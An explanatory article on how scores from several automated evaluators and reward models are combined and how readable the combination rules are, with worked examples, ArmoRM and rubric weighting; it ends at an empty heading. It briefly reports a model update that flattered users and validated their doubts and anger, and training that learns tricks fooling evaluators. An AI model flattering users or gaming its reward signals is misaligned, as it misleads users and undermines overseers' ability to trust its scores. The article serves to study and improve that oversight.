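# Interpretable Combination Rules for Automated Evaluators

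## What is a combination rule, and why would an overseer want to read it?

A combination rule is a function that turns the scores of several automated evaluators into one score or decision. An automated evaluator is a model or program that scores an answer, typically one a language model wrote in reply to a user. Developers rely on them because many requests have no answer key and people cannot rate every answer by hand. One evaluator might score truthfulness, another brevity, and another the absence of harmful content, so someone has to decide how much each score counts. A combination rule is interpretable if a person can read it, follow it by hand for one answer, and edit it.

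OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a feature the company is phasing out, contains a small example of a combination rule. A developer wants a model to output a name and an email address, attaches one evaluator to each field, and combines their scores with the formula "(name + email) / 2". The email check returns 0 or 1, while the name check returns anything from 0 to 1, so a misspelt name still gets some credit. A reader of the formula can work out that an answer with the wrong email scores at most 0.5. The reader can also see that a perfect name with a wrong email scores the same as a correct email with a name that scores 0, although the developer cares more about getting the email exactly right.

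### Notation

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, give a convenient notation. Let $x$ be a prompt and $a$ an answer to it. Each of $K$ evaluators reads the pair and returns a number, producing a list of scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$. The combination rule is a function $f$ that maps this list to a single number, $f(s_1, \dots, s_K)$. Because $f$ does not take the text of the answer as input, two answers with the same scores get the same result, however different their text.

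A developer can write $f$ by hand or fit it to data. Fitting requires target labels, which are the ratings or preferences that the rule should predict. If $y$ is the target label of an answer, the developer chooses the parameters of $f$ that minimize the average of $(f(s_1, \dots, s_K) - y)^2$. Sprejer and colleagues did this with ten evaluators and 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and model-written answers. Their labels came from a large language model that rated the answers as fourteen personas, among them a child, a professor and a chief executive, so the fitted rule approximates simulated raters rather than human ones.

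José Faustino, a member of the same team, explained why it helps to use several evaluators in a blog post on an earlier version of the project. A model may learn a trick that fools one evaluator, but the biases of many independent evaluators should roughly cancel. This depends on the evaluators being independent. Those built on similar language models may make the same mistakes, and Sprejer and colleagues list correlated errors among the risks. The choice of $f$ also matters, because a rule that takes the highest score lets a single corrupted evaluator pass an unsafe answer.

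### Kinds of evaluator

A prompted judge is a language model with written instructions for scoring. Sprejer and colleagues' truthfulness judge returns a score from 0.0 to 4.0 with one decimal place. Its instructions describe each band of the scale, cap the score at 0.9 if any core claim is demonstrably false, and leave tone and usefulness to other judges. The cap is also a decision rule, but it is inside the evaluator, so someone who reads only $f$ will not see it.

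A reward model learns its standard from examples instead of instructions. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, describe the usual recipe. Developers take a pretrained language model, add an output layer that produces one number $R$, and train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the human choice,

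$$p = \sigma\big(R(\text{preferred}) - R(\text{other})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The zero point is arbitrary. A reward model's 2.3 and a prompted judge's 2.3 on a four-point scale have nothing to do with each other until somebody rescales them.

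A classifier estimates which category a text belongs to, and a developer can use the estimate as a score. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), a fixed toxicity classifier scores harmlessness, simple programmed checks score everything else, and the basic rule weights all the scores equally on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers avoided prompted judges and reward models because scoring errors from those would have added noise to the training signal.

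### What people do with the combined score

Combination rules have the largest consequences when they are used in training. In reward-based training, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the combination rule scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over many prompts, this pushes the model towards whatever the rule rewards, including things that nobody meant to reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this kind of training with several reward signals, whose "relative weighting" helps shape the finished model's behaviour.

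Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged and instead samples $n$ answers to a prompt, keeping the one that the rule scores highest. A larger $n$ makes selection stricter, which gives more chances to find an answer that scores well for a bad reason. Because the method is simple, researchers often use it as a stand-in for reward-based training; Go and colleagues sampled as many as 256 answers for each of 100 prompts. A related use is routing, where a system with several models sends each query to the one expected to handle it best, based on the evaluators' scores.

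Release decisions and monitoring also combine scores, often without a formula. In April 2025 OpenAI was considering an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update did well on test datasets and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, then withdrew it after monitoring over the following weekend showed that the model was flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. The company has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the user trial looks good. OpenAI had first let high scores make up for a warning, and then made acceptable behaviour a gate, which is a condition that must hold before other scores count.

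### Three senses of "interpretable"

In the plainest sense, a rule is interpretable if a person can compute its result. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called a model simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses nearly the same definition. Lipton argued that no family of models is simulatable by nature, since a linear model with enough inputs is harder to follow than a compact neural network. Combination rules are usually simulatable because $K$ is small. But when every prompt has its own rule, a person can check any one of them but will not read them all. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, for example, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate list of 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts.

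Another sense is that a person can split one decision into contributions from each feature. Go and colleagues scored answers on fourteen features, thirteen of them with a prompted language model, and combined the scores with fitted coefficients. In one of their examples, the question is what a person can create with Java programming. One answer is a full sentence about applications that run on a computer, and the other is the single word "Robots". For the three features with the largest coefficients, the table shows each coefficient multiplied by the difference between the two answers' scores. The scores are standardised, so 0 is the training-data average.

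| Feature | Coefficient | Score of the full sentence | Score of "Robots" | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.172 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.232 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | −0.569 | 0.422 |

On these features the full sentence leads by about 0.83, and half of that lead comes from factuality, even though factuality has the smallest coefficient of the three. "Robots" is a lazy answer, but people do program robots in Java, so it is hard to see why the answer should score below average on facts.

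The last sense concerns change. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing one input will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. They point out that anyone who can compute a model's output can also predict the effect of a change, but the reverse does not hold. A person can look up the effect of removing one word from a text without being able to add up thousands of word weights by hand. Their main example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk, probably because asthma patients received prompt and aggressive care. The model gave asthma its own term, so doctors could see the error and an expert could set the term to zero.

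An overseer can use a combination rule to predict only the score. Setting the factuality coefficient in the table to zero will certainly cut the lead from 0.83 to 0.40, but this arithmetic doesn't show what a language model would learn to write after training on the edited rule.

All three senses differ from explaining an opaque score after the fact. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method for producing such after-the-fact explanations. The method proposes reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another, then adds the suspected feature to an answer or removes it, and checks whether the score changes as expected. These tests can support an explanation, but it remains a hypothesis about the reward model, whereas the contributions in the table are the calculation itself.

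### The argument for oversight

Go and colleagues object that ordinary reward models reduce a complex preference to one number, so an overseer cannot tell which factors determined that number. They propose replacing the hard question of whether a text is preferable with easier ones, such as whether it is informative or easy to read, and combining the answers by a rule the overseer can see.

One reason to read a combination rule is to find a consideration it neglects. When Sprejer and colleagues inspected their fitted rule, truthfulness and instruction following ranked near the top and harmlessness near the bottom, which they called concerning for safety-critical uses. Because the labels were simulated, the ranking isn't evidence about what people value. But an overseer would still want to know about it before using the rule, and a single opaque score would have hidden it.

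A visible rule also makes a decision easier to contest. Lipton, writing about European proposals for a right to explanation, argued that a useful explanation must contain claims that someone can show to be false, and must come with a way to change the decision if they are. The low factuality score for "Robots" is such a claim, and someone who disputes it can substitute a better number and recompute the result. If both answers had the same factuality score, the full sentence would still win on these features, so the objection could be correct without changing the decision.

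*JudgeProfile* (2026) argues that improving a judge's perception does not settle whose standards it should apply, and that developers should state which attributes take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them. If those priorities sit in a separate rule, a hospital and a comedy site can use the same evaluators with different weights, without retraining them. A fitted rule has to be refitted when an evaluator is added or removed, though Faustino expected this to require few resources for a small rule.

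The sycophancy episode at OpenAI only partly supports the argument. The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A reader could see that kind of problem in a written rule, because the rule shows how much weight each signal gets. But OpenAI also had no release evaluation for sycophancy, and reading a rule doesn't reveal a consideration that nobody built an evaluator for.

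### Two doubts

A readable combination rule explains only the last step of an evaluation, where the scores are combined. The scores themselves usually come from neural networks that nobody can read in the same way. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying the insides of reward models, calls these models the least mechanistically understood part of the process that aligns language models. Its main experimental result is that, in two production reward models, dividing the score linearly among internal components did not predict which components were causally important. A linear breakdown is exact for a weighted sum of evaluators, but it was a poor guide to the workings of the evaluators themselves. Lipton had made the general point a decade earlier that a model whose parts are supposed to be meaningful needs meaningful inputs.

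*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 2026) reports that the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often. Staff compared outputs with and without the creatures under separate reward signals. They found that one signal, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, and they removed it. Because the signals were separate, staff could trace the problem to one of them, but neither its label nor a correct reading of its weight would have revealed the fault.

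The other doubt is that a rule simple enough to read may be inaccurate because it misses how people really weigh things. *JudgeProfile* uses a linear model of priorities, but notes that judges may weigh attributes differently from one query to the next, or let one attribute alter the importance of another. It gives this as a possible reason why retraining the whole judge beat adjusting the weights for three of the four judges tested. Gunjal and colleagues compared a fixed weighted sum of criteria with holistic scoring, in which one judge reads the whole rubric and gives an overall score. Training with holistic scoring produced better models overall. They describe the weighted sum as easier to interpret and control, but potentially brittle. Weld and Bansal thought linear models were often inaccurate, but they also cite medical work in which a richer readable model, with a fitted curve for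 each input and terms for pairs of inputs, was nearly as accurate as neural networks. That work had a moderate number of inputs, each with a clear meaning. Most sets of evaluators are small enough to meet the first condition, but whether each input has a clear meaning depends on the evaluators.

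## Which rules can be read, and what does each one say?

Suppose three evaluators score answers from 0 to 1, one for accuracy ($s_1$), one for harmlessness ($s_2$) and one for clarity ($s_3$). Answer P gets 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. It is accurate and clear, but it contains something that could hurt someone. Answer Q gets 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, so it is much safer but somewhat less accurate and clear. The combination rule determines which answer wins. The table applies six simple rules to the pair, with weights $w_1 = 0.5$, $w_2 = 0.2$ and $w_3 = 0.3$ for the rules that use them.

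| Rule | Formula | P | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k$ | 0.667 | 0.700 | Q |
| Weighted sum | $\sum_k w_k s_k$ | 0.760 | 0.690 | P |
| Minimum | $\min_k s_k$ | 0.200 | 0.600 | Q |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_k s_k\right)^{1/K}$ | 0.545 | 0.695 | Q |
| Weighted geometric mean | $\prod_k s_k^{w_k}$ | 0.666 | 0.686 | Q |
| Gate, then weighted sum | $\sum_k w_k s_k$ if $s_2 \ge 0.5$, otherwise reject | rejected | 0.690 | Q |

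### Means and weighted sums

Under the plain mean, a tenth of a point on any evaluator counts as much as a tenth on any other. Equal weights are still a choice of weights, though developers may use the mean to avoid defending one. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that rank countries, makes this point and adds that equal weighting can hide a lack of evidence or agreement about better weights. The result also depends on which evaluators are on the list. Suppose a developer adds a readability evaluator whose scores match those for clarity. It provides no new information about either answer, but the mean of P rises to 0.725 and the mean of Q falls to 0.675, so P now wins.

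A weighted sum puts the judgement in plain view. P leads Q by 0.2 on accuracy and by 0.3 on clarity, and trails by 0.6 on harmlessness, so its overall lead is

$$0.2\,w_1 - 0.6\,w_2 + 0.3\,w_3 = 0.10 - 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.07.$$

High scores on accuracy and clarity have made up for a low score on harmlessness, an effect called compensation. The ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their scores. Here a loss of 0.1 on harmlessness lowers the combined score as much as a loss of 0.04 on accuracy. The rate is the same across the scale, so a fall in harmlessness from 0.9 to 0.8 has the same effect as a fall from 0.1 to 0. The OECD notes that people usually set such weights to reflect importance, but in the formula they work as trade-offs.

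Q wins if harmlessness has more than about 0.28 of the weight and accuracy and clarity share the rest in their present ratio of 5 to 3. If $h$ is the weight on harmlessness, the total for P is $0.9 - 0.7h$ and the total for Q is $0.6625 + 0.1375h$, and the two are equal at $h = 0.2375 / 0.8375$. A developer who raises the weight on harmlessness from a quarter to a third therefore changes the winner from P to Q.

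The weighted sum is attractive mainly because anyone can do this calculation for any pair of answers, but it is less good at expressing a prohibition. At $h = 0.29$, Q beats P, but an answer with perfect accuracy, perfect clarity and a harmlessness score of zero still beats Q, by 0.710 to 0.702. Raising the weight to deal with one bad answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the next bad answer will lose.

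Rubrics often use sums of this kind. Gunjal and colleagues judged each criterion separately as met or unmet, added the weights of the criteria that an answer met, and divided by the total weight so that rubrics of different lengths gave comparable rewards. They gave 1.0 to criteria labelled "Essential", 0.7 to "Important" ones and 0.3 to "Optional" ones. They gave pitfalls 0.9 and worded them so that an answer earned the points by avoiding the mistake. Because 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 1.0, an answer that fails an essential criterion can make up the whole loss by meeting one important and one optional criterion. In a weighted sum, a criterion is essential in the ordinary sense only if its weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others.

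Some rubrics use negative weights for behaviour to avoid and then clip the total to the range from 0 to 1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this version and observes that meeting easy criteria can still make up for missing a critical one. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, also object that answers with quite different patterns of met and unmet criteria can receive the same reward. They treat the whole pattern as evidence of the answer's quality, accounting for how hard each criterion is to meet and how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones.

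### Rules that limit compensation

The minimum allows no compensation. An answer's result is its worst score, so a reader can see at once which evaluator decided it. The rule ignores every other score. Raising Q's accuracy from 0.7 to 1.0 would leave its result at 0.6, and an answer with 0.2 on all three evaluators would tie with P. The rule also requires comparable scales, because it treats 0.6 for clarity as just as bad as 0.6 for harmlessness. If one evaluator is stricter than the others, it will decide most of the results, and a faulty evaluator that always returns 0 will reduce every result to 0.

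With a geometric mean, a high score can still make up for a low one, but the lower the score, the larger the gain needed elsewhere to offset it. Raising P's harmlessness from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies the product of its scores by 1.5. To get the same improvement from accuracy, P would have to go from 0.9 to 1.35, which is above the top of the scale. Q has no very low score, so raising its harmlessness by 0.1 has about the same effect as raising its accuracy by 0.09. OECD concludes that countries with low scores do better under a linear index, but that a geometric one gives them more reason to work on their weakest areas.

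The geometric mean depends on where zero is on each scale. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score doesn't change any ranking under a weighted sum, because every total rises by the same amount. Under the geometric mean, the same change reverses the ranking of P and Q, because the product of the scores becomes 0.972 for P and 0.756 for Q. A developer therefore can't apply this rule to the raw output of a reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary and whose scores may be negative.

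Unlike all of these rules, a gate removes some answers from the comparison. A minimum harmlessness of 0.5 rejects P, however accurate it is. The threshold is easy to state in a policy and to check. It is also abrupt, because an answer scoring 0.49 is rejected and one scoring 0.51 is not, even if a second run of the evaluator would have swapped their scores. Above the threshold, harmlessness counts only to the extent that the next rule includes it. If every candidate fails, the developer needs another rule for what to do.

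Developers can also build conditions into the sum itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers groups of criteria that earn points only if every criterion in the group is met. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) replaces the unordered checklist with a graph showing which criteria depend on which others.

The weighted sum and the weighted geometric mean in the table use the same scores and weights but lead to different choices between P and Q. Two overseers could agree on every number and still disagree about which answer is better, because one thinks that clear writing can make up for harm and the other doesn't. Choosing the form of the rule is therefore a value judgement. I suspect people overlook it more easily than the weights, since a choice between adding and multiplying looks like a technical matter. The OECD handbook treats it as a question of policy. If an analyst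 decides that economic growth can't compensate for a loss of social cohesion, neither a linear nor a geometric index is suitable. The handbook finds no objective way to settle such choices and asks whoever builds the index to state the aims openly and test the rule against them.

### Short decision trees

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests, in which the result of each test determines the next one. The tests divide the possible scores into regions, or leaves, and each leaf has a fixed output:

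$$f(s) = \sum_{\ell} c_\ell \, \mathbf{1}[s \in R_\ell],$$

where $R_\ell$ is a region, $c_\ell$ is its output, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for the region that contains the scores and 0 for all others. A tree can also compare two answers by testing the differences between their scores. For example: if harmlessness differs by more than 0.3, choose the safer answer; otherwise choose the more accurate one. P and Q differ by 0.6 on harmlessness, so the tree selects Q and never reaches accuracy.

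Li (2025) fitted trees of this second kind to preferences between pairs of answers from HelpSteer2, in which people had rated answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each step of the fitting adds the test that best separates the pairs where the judge preferred the first answer from the rest. Each leaf outputs the share of its pairs where the first answer won. Li limited the trees to three levels, so each tree has at most seven tests and applies at most three to any one pair.

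Because the preferences can come from anyone, the same method can compare judges. Li fitted separate trees to the choices of humans, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, all on the same ratings. The human and GPT-4o trees both tested helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence, while the Llama-3.1-8B tree started with verbosity. Both language models date from 2024 and few people would now choose them as judges, but the example shows that a tree gives readers an order of considerations. I would not read too much into the human tree, because "helpfulness" in this dataset means overall helpfulness, so the first test mostly records that people prefer the answer they consider more helpful.

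Li also built a reward model by fitting a tree to ratings that a language model had predicted. The tree's first tests compared differences in predicted helpfulness with thresholds of about 0.03. A person can easily read such a threshold but would struggle to explain why it should be there.

Trees handle gradual trade-offs badly, since a tree with eight leaves has at most eight different outputs. Trees that compare pairs can also produce circular preferences. For example, suppose the two-step tree above compares answers A, B and C, which score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 respectively on accuracy and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on harmlessness. B beats A and C beats B, because in each case harmlessness differs by only 0.2 and accuracy decides. But A beats C, because their harmlessness differs by 0.4. No ranking of the three fits these results. A rule that scores each answer separately never has this problem.

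### Additive models

A weighted sum draws a straight line for each evaluator. An additive model allows a curve:

$$f(s) = g_1(s_1) + g_2(s_2) + \dots + g_K(s_K).$$

Suppose accuracy and clarity keep their straight lines, $0.5\,s_1$ and $0.3\,s_3$, while the harmlessness curve is flat at 0 for scores of 0.5 and above and falls by 0.1 for every 0.1 the score drops below that. P then scores $0.45 - 0.30 + 0.27 = 0.42$ and Q scores $0.35 + 0 + 0.18 = 0.53$. Even with perfect accuracy and clarity, P would reach only 0.50, still less than Q. The curve has much of the effect of a gate without the sudden drop at the threshold, and a developer can redraw it to make the penalty softer or harder.

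In the additive model that Sprejer and colleagues fitted to ten judges, each $g_k$ is a spline, a smooth curve assembled from a few simple pieces (five to ten per judge), and the fitting procedure penalizes curves that bend too much. Plotting the ten curves can show patterns that a list of ten weights would hide, such as conciseness helping only up to a point. Readers should interpret how much a curve rises or falls between two scores, not its height, because adding 1 to one curve and subtracting 1 from another leaves every result unchanged.

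The weighted geometric mean belongs to this family. Its logarithm is $\sum_k w_k \log s_k$, so it ranks answers exactly as an additive model with logarithmic curves does. Very low scores are hard to compensate for because the logarithm is steep near zero. The minimum does not belong to this family, because the effect of raising one score depends on whether another is lower.

That dependence is what an additive model cannot express. Clarity is normally a virtue, but clear instructions for something dangerous are worse than muddled ones, and no single curve for clarity can capture both facts. A developer can add terms for chosen pairs of evaluators:

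$$f(s) = \sum_k g_k(s_k) + \sum_{(j,k)} g_{jk}(s_j, s_k).$$

Subtracting $0.5\,s_3(1 - s_2)$ from the weighted sum in the table adds a penalty that is large only when an answer is both clear and harmful. It lowers P's score by 0.36 to 0.40 and Q's by 0.06 to 0.63. With this penalty, more clarity lowers the score of an answer as harmful as P but still raises the score of one as safe as Q.

Each pairwise term is a surface that a person can inspect as a coloured grid. The number of possible pairs grows from 3 with three evaluators to 45 with ten, so the rule stays readable only if the developer keeps just a few. Pairwise terms also make the single curves harder to interpret. The clarity terms in the example, $0.3\,s_3 - 0.5\,s_3(1 - s_2)$, are equal to $-0.2\,s_3 + 0.5\,s_2 s_3$. The first form gives clarity a positive weight and penalizes harmful clarity, while the second gives clarity a negative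 weight and rewards harmless clarity. A person who reads the clarity term by itself may therefore misjudge whether clarity raises or lowers the result. A rule with pairwise terms also leaves out any effect that depends on three scores together.

### Weights that change with the prompt

All the rules so far treat a question about medicine and a question about algebra alike. A developer may prefer to let the weights depend on the prompt $x$:

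$$f(x, s) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, s_k.$$

With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for a medical question, Q scores 0.72 and P scores 0.62. With weights of 0.65, 0.05 and 0.3 for an algebra problem, P scores higher, by 0.865 to 0.675. If a person wrote down both sets of weights and the kind of prompt each applies to, the rule would be as readable as any weighted sum. The rule is harder to read when a neural network chooses the weights.

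ArmoRM, short for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model, is the best-known example. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argued in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety should count heavily for prompts that could easily lead to unsafe answers and much less for help with mathematics. They built ArmoRM in two stages.

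In ArmoRM's first stage, a language model reads the prompt and the answer, and a linear layer turns its internal summary into 19 scores with names such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability. The researchers trained this layer to predict ratings from several public datasets, after converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They kept similar objectives from different datasets separate, so ArmoRM has two helpfulness scores, one based on ratings by about 200 human annotators and the other on ratings by GPT-4, which followed different instructions from the annotators.

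In the second stage, a small network takes only the prompt as input and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues call it a gating network, although it does not impose a condition that must hold. They trained it on pairs of answers with a known preference and left the rest of the model unchanged.

Between the stages there is a correction for length. Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so a sum with non-negative weights would have rewarded long answers. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others,

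$$r_k' = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}},$$

and chose each $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. The final score is $R = \sum_k w_k(x)\, r_k'$. Multiplying this out gathers all the corrections into a single term, $-\big(\sum_k w_k(x)\lambda_k\big)\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$, which is why verbosity can end up with a negative coefficient although the network never produces a negative weight.

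In a blog post about the model, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) work through an example in which the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful" and the response lists nine words. The largest coefficients are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for following instructions. Their code confirms that the final score is the sum of the 19 scores, each multiplied by its coefficient, so a person can check the decision line by line. But the coefficients don't explain why code complexity should matter most for a list of synonyms. The code complexity score may measure something else on prompts unrelated to programming, or the network may have learned a correlation from its training pairs.

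A person can read each of ArmoRM's decisions but not the policy behind the weights. That policy is in a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, with about two million connections between those layers alone. An overseer who wants to know when safety gets a high weight has to try many prompts and generalize from the results. Averages don't help much either. *reward-lens*, which uses ArmoRM as a stress test for its software, does not summarize the weighting network as one fixed direction because that would be misleading.

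The weights also don't depend on the answer. The rule scores all answers to the same prompt with the same weighted sum, so a gain on one criterion still offsets a loss on another at a constant rate. If a prompt looks like harmless mathematics and safety gets almost no weight, an unexpectedly dangerous answer will receive almost no penalty.

### What followed ArmoRM

ArmoRM led the RewardBench leaderboard when it came out in May 2024, but newer reward models have overtaken it. On the harder RewardBench 2, it scores 66.5, against 71.8 for a later model of about the same size, according to a table in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025). Other reward models try to make the combination easier to read. Li's reward model keeps ArmoRM's first stage, with five predicted ratings instead of nineteen, and replaces the weighting network with the short tree, which gives one fixed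 rule for all prompts. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds the score from features found inside the language model. An auxiliary network describes each text with a few active features from a large set. The weights on such features are typically fixed, which gives the reader one list to examine but gives up the flexibility that ArmoRM was built for.

Other researchers kept the changing weights but dropped the named objectives. Their models learn several scoring components, called experts, from preference pairs alone, and a network called a router sets each expert's weight for each prompt. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026; not the ArmoRM group) examined what the experts in such models had learned. In a conventional version, the router gave the experts nearly equal weights whatever the prompt. The weights scored 0.996 on a scale where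 1 means perfectly equal. The experts also behaved much alike.

The researchers then added training penalties that pushed the router to concentrate its weights, use all the experts, and keep their judgements distinct. This reduced the figure to 0.157 and lowered accuracy by two to three points. They labelled each expert with the topic that dominated its most heavily weighted prompts. In new data, 85% of the prompts on which an expert had the most weight belonged to its topic, compared with 61% in the conventional model. The router gave the "professional" expert 0.989 of the weight for a legal question about noise complaints, and the "cooking" expert 0.877 for a question about resting chopped garlic.

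An overseer can summarize that policy in a sentence, which nobody can do for ArmoRM's. But ArmoRM's objectives are named after standards, while "cooking" is only a topic, so a reader still doesn't know what the cooking expert rewards in an answer about garlic.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, take up this gap. They describe an expert by the pairs of answers on which its weight times the difference between its two scores is largest,

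$$w_k(x)\,\big[r_k(x, a) - r_k(x, b)\big],$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two answers. A language model then summarizes what those pairs have in common. The product is the expert's contribution to the gap between the answers. An expert can have a high weight and score both answers alike, or see a large difference on a prompt where it has almost no weight, and in neither case does it affect the decision much.

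On Reddit data, an expert agreed with the whole model about which answer was better in about 93% of the pairs that this method selected. In the same model, the figure was 78% for pairs selected by weight alone and 86% for pairs selected by score difference alone. This agreement indicates that the examples represent what the expert does in actual decisions, but it does not establish that the summary is right. The researchers say their method cannot guarantee that an expert corresponds to any meaningful standard.

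### Small neural networks

A developer can also drop the requirement that the rule have a simple form and give the scores to a small neural network. Sprejer and colleagues tried one with a single hidden layer,

$$f(s) = W_2 \, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 s + b_1) + b_2,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and the hidden layer has between 32 and 128 units. With ten judges this makes 385 parameters at the small end and 1,537 at the large end. A patient person could work out one result by hand, so in the narrowest sense the network is simulatable. It predicted the target labels barely better than the additive model did.

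Such a network can represent nearly any dependence among the scores. For example, it can compute the smaller of accuracy and harmlessness as $s_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(s_1 - s_2)$, which for P gives $0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$. A trained network might contain this rule, or something close to it, spread over dozens of units, and someone reading the parameters would probably not notice it.

The network can still be read exactly for a single answer. As long as no unit switches on or off, it is a weighted sum plus a constant, and a program can calculate the weights at that point. For P, they might show that only harmlessness matters, but they hold only near P, and the weights at Q may be quite different. Sprejer and colleagues suggest looking at the size of the learned parameters, or shuffling one judge's scores and measuring how much worse the predictions get. Both would describe the network's average behaviour,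 which is less information than an overseer gets from ten curves.

### Holistic scoring

Holistic scoring leaves no separate scores to combine. Gunjal and colleagues write the rating of their single judge as

$$r = f_\phi\big(x, a, \{d_j\}\big),$$

where the $d_j$ are the criteria with their labels and $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the judge. The judge sees labels such as "Essential" instead of numerical weights and gives a rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. They wanted to spare developers the work of tuning weights by hand.

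Because the judge reads the text, it can distinguish cases that have the same three scores. The seemingly harmful part of P might be a warning that a harmlessness evaluator misread, or it might be working instructions for hurting someone. P would score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 either way, so every other rule here would treat the two cases alike, but a good judge would tell them apart.

With a holistic rule, a reader can see the rubric and the final rating, but the whole language model is involved in getting from one to the other. Any reasons the judge writes may be useful, but the same model generates them, and they need not match what produced the rating. An overseer who changes a criterion from "Important" to "Essential" can rerun the judge to see the effect, but cannot work out beforehand whether P or Q will be rated higher.

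## Where do the weights come from?

The weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 that made answer P beat answer Q were arbitrary. A developer who has to defend a rule needs a better source for them. People can choose the weights directly or fit them to human labels or a written policy. Other methods derive them from the evaluators' scores with few labels or none. Depending on the source, a weight of 0.3 on clarity may mean that somebody thinks clarity matters that much, that clarity helps predict what raters chose, or that the clarity evaluator is seldom wrong.

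### Weights that people set

A rubric author lists the criteria, states how important each one is, and converts those statements into numbers, as Gunjal and colleagues did with their labels from "Essential" to "Optional". This method needs no data, and the author can explain every number, but it assumes that the author can foresee how the criteria will interact.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, illustrate the difficulty with a question about the capital of France. One answer names Paris, while the other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness, heading and closing are the only criteria and have equal weights, the wrong answer wins by two thirds to one third. If correctness instead counts twice as much as each of the others, the weights become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two answers tie, even though the person setting the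 weights intended correctness to matter most. A weight's effect also depends on how widely each evaluator's scores vary, which that person rarely knows in advance.

When every prompt has its own rubric, nobody can weight them all by hand, so developers ask a language model to do it. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of asking. They changed only the weights, keeping the criteria and yes/no verdicts the same, and measured how often the weighted sum picked the answer that a benchmark marks as better. On the RubricBench benchmark, equal weights were right 77.1% of the time, and weights that GPT-4.1 assigned all at once were right 77.8%. On the chat questions of a second benchmark, RM-Bench, equal weights scored 74.0% and the assigned weights 73.1%. Asking for coarse importance labels, as Gunjal and colleagues did, beat both methods on both benchmarks, at 78.2% and 76.0%.

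The method that Yang and colleagues propose asks a simpler question: which of two criteria is more important for this prompt? The model answers for every pair, in both orders, and the method treats a pair as equal if the two orders give different answers. It then fills a table of ratios. The entry $a_{ij}$ is a fixed number $\alpha$ if criterion $i$ is more important than $j$, $1/\alpha$ if it is less important, and 1 if they are equal. If some set of weights satisfied every comparison exactly, each entry would equal $w_i / w_j$, and therefore

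$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, w_j = \sum_j w_i = K w_i.$$

If the comparisons were fully consistent, the weights would be an eigenvector of the table. Real comparisons contradict one another to some extent, so the method uses the leading eigenvector as a compromise and prompts the model to reconsider its comparisons if the contradictions are large. The method raised accuracy to 79.5% on RubricBench and 76.9% on the RM-Bench questions.

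The comparisons establish which criteria matter more, but how much more depends on $\alpha$, which the researchers chose. In the Paris example, $\alpha = 2$ produces the tie, while with $\alpha = 3$ the correct answer wins 0.6 to 0.4. They selected $\alpha$ separately for each benchmark, which may have helped their method somewhat, although they report that results changed little once $\alpha$ was at least 2. They also removed the weights that came with the rubrics, so the experiment doesn't test weights chosen by human experts.

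### Weights fitted to human labels

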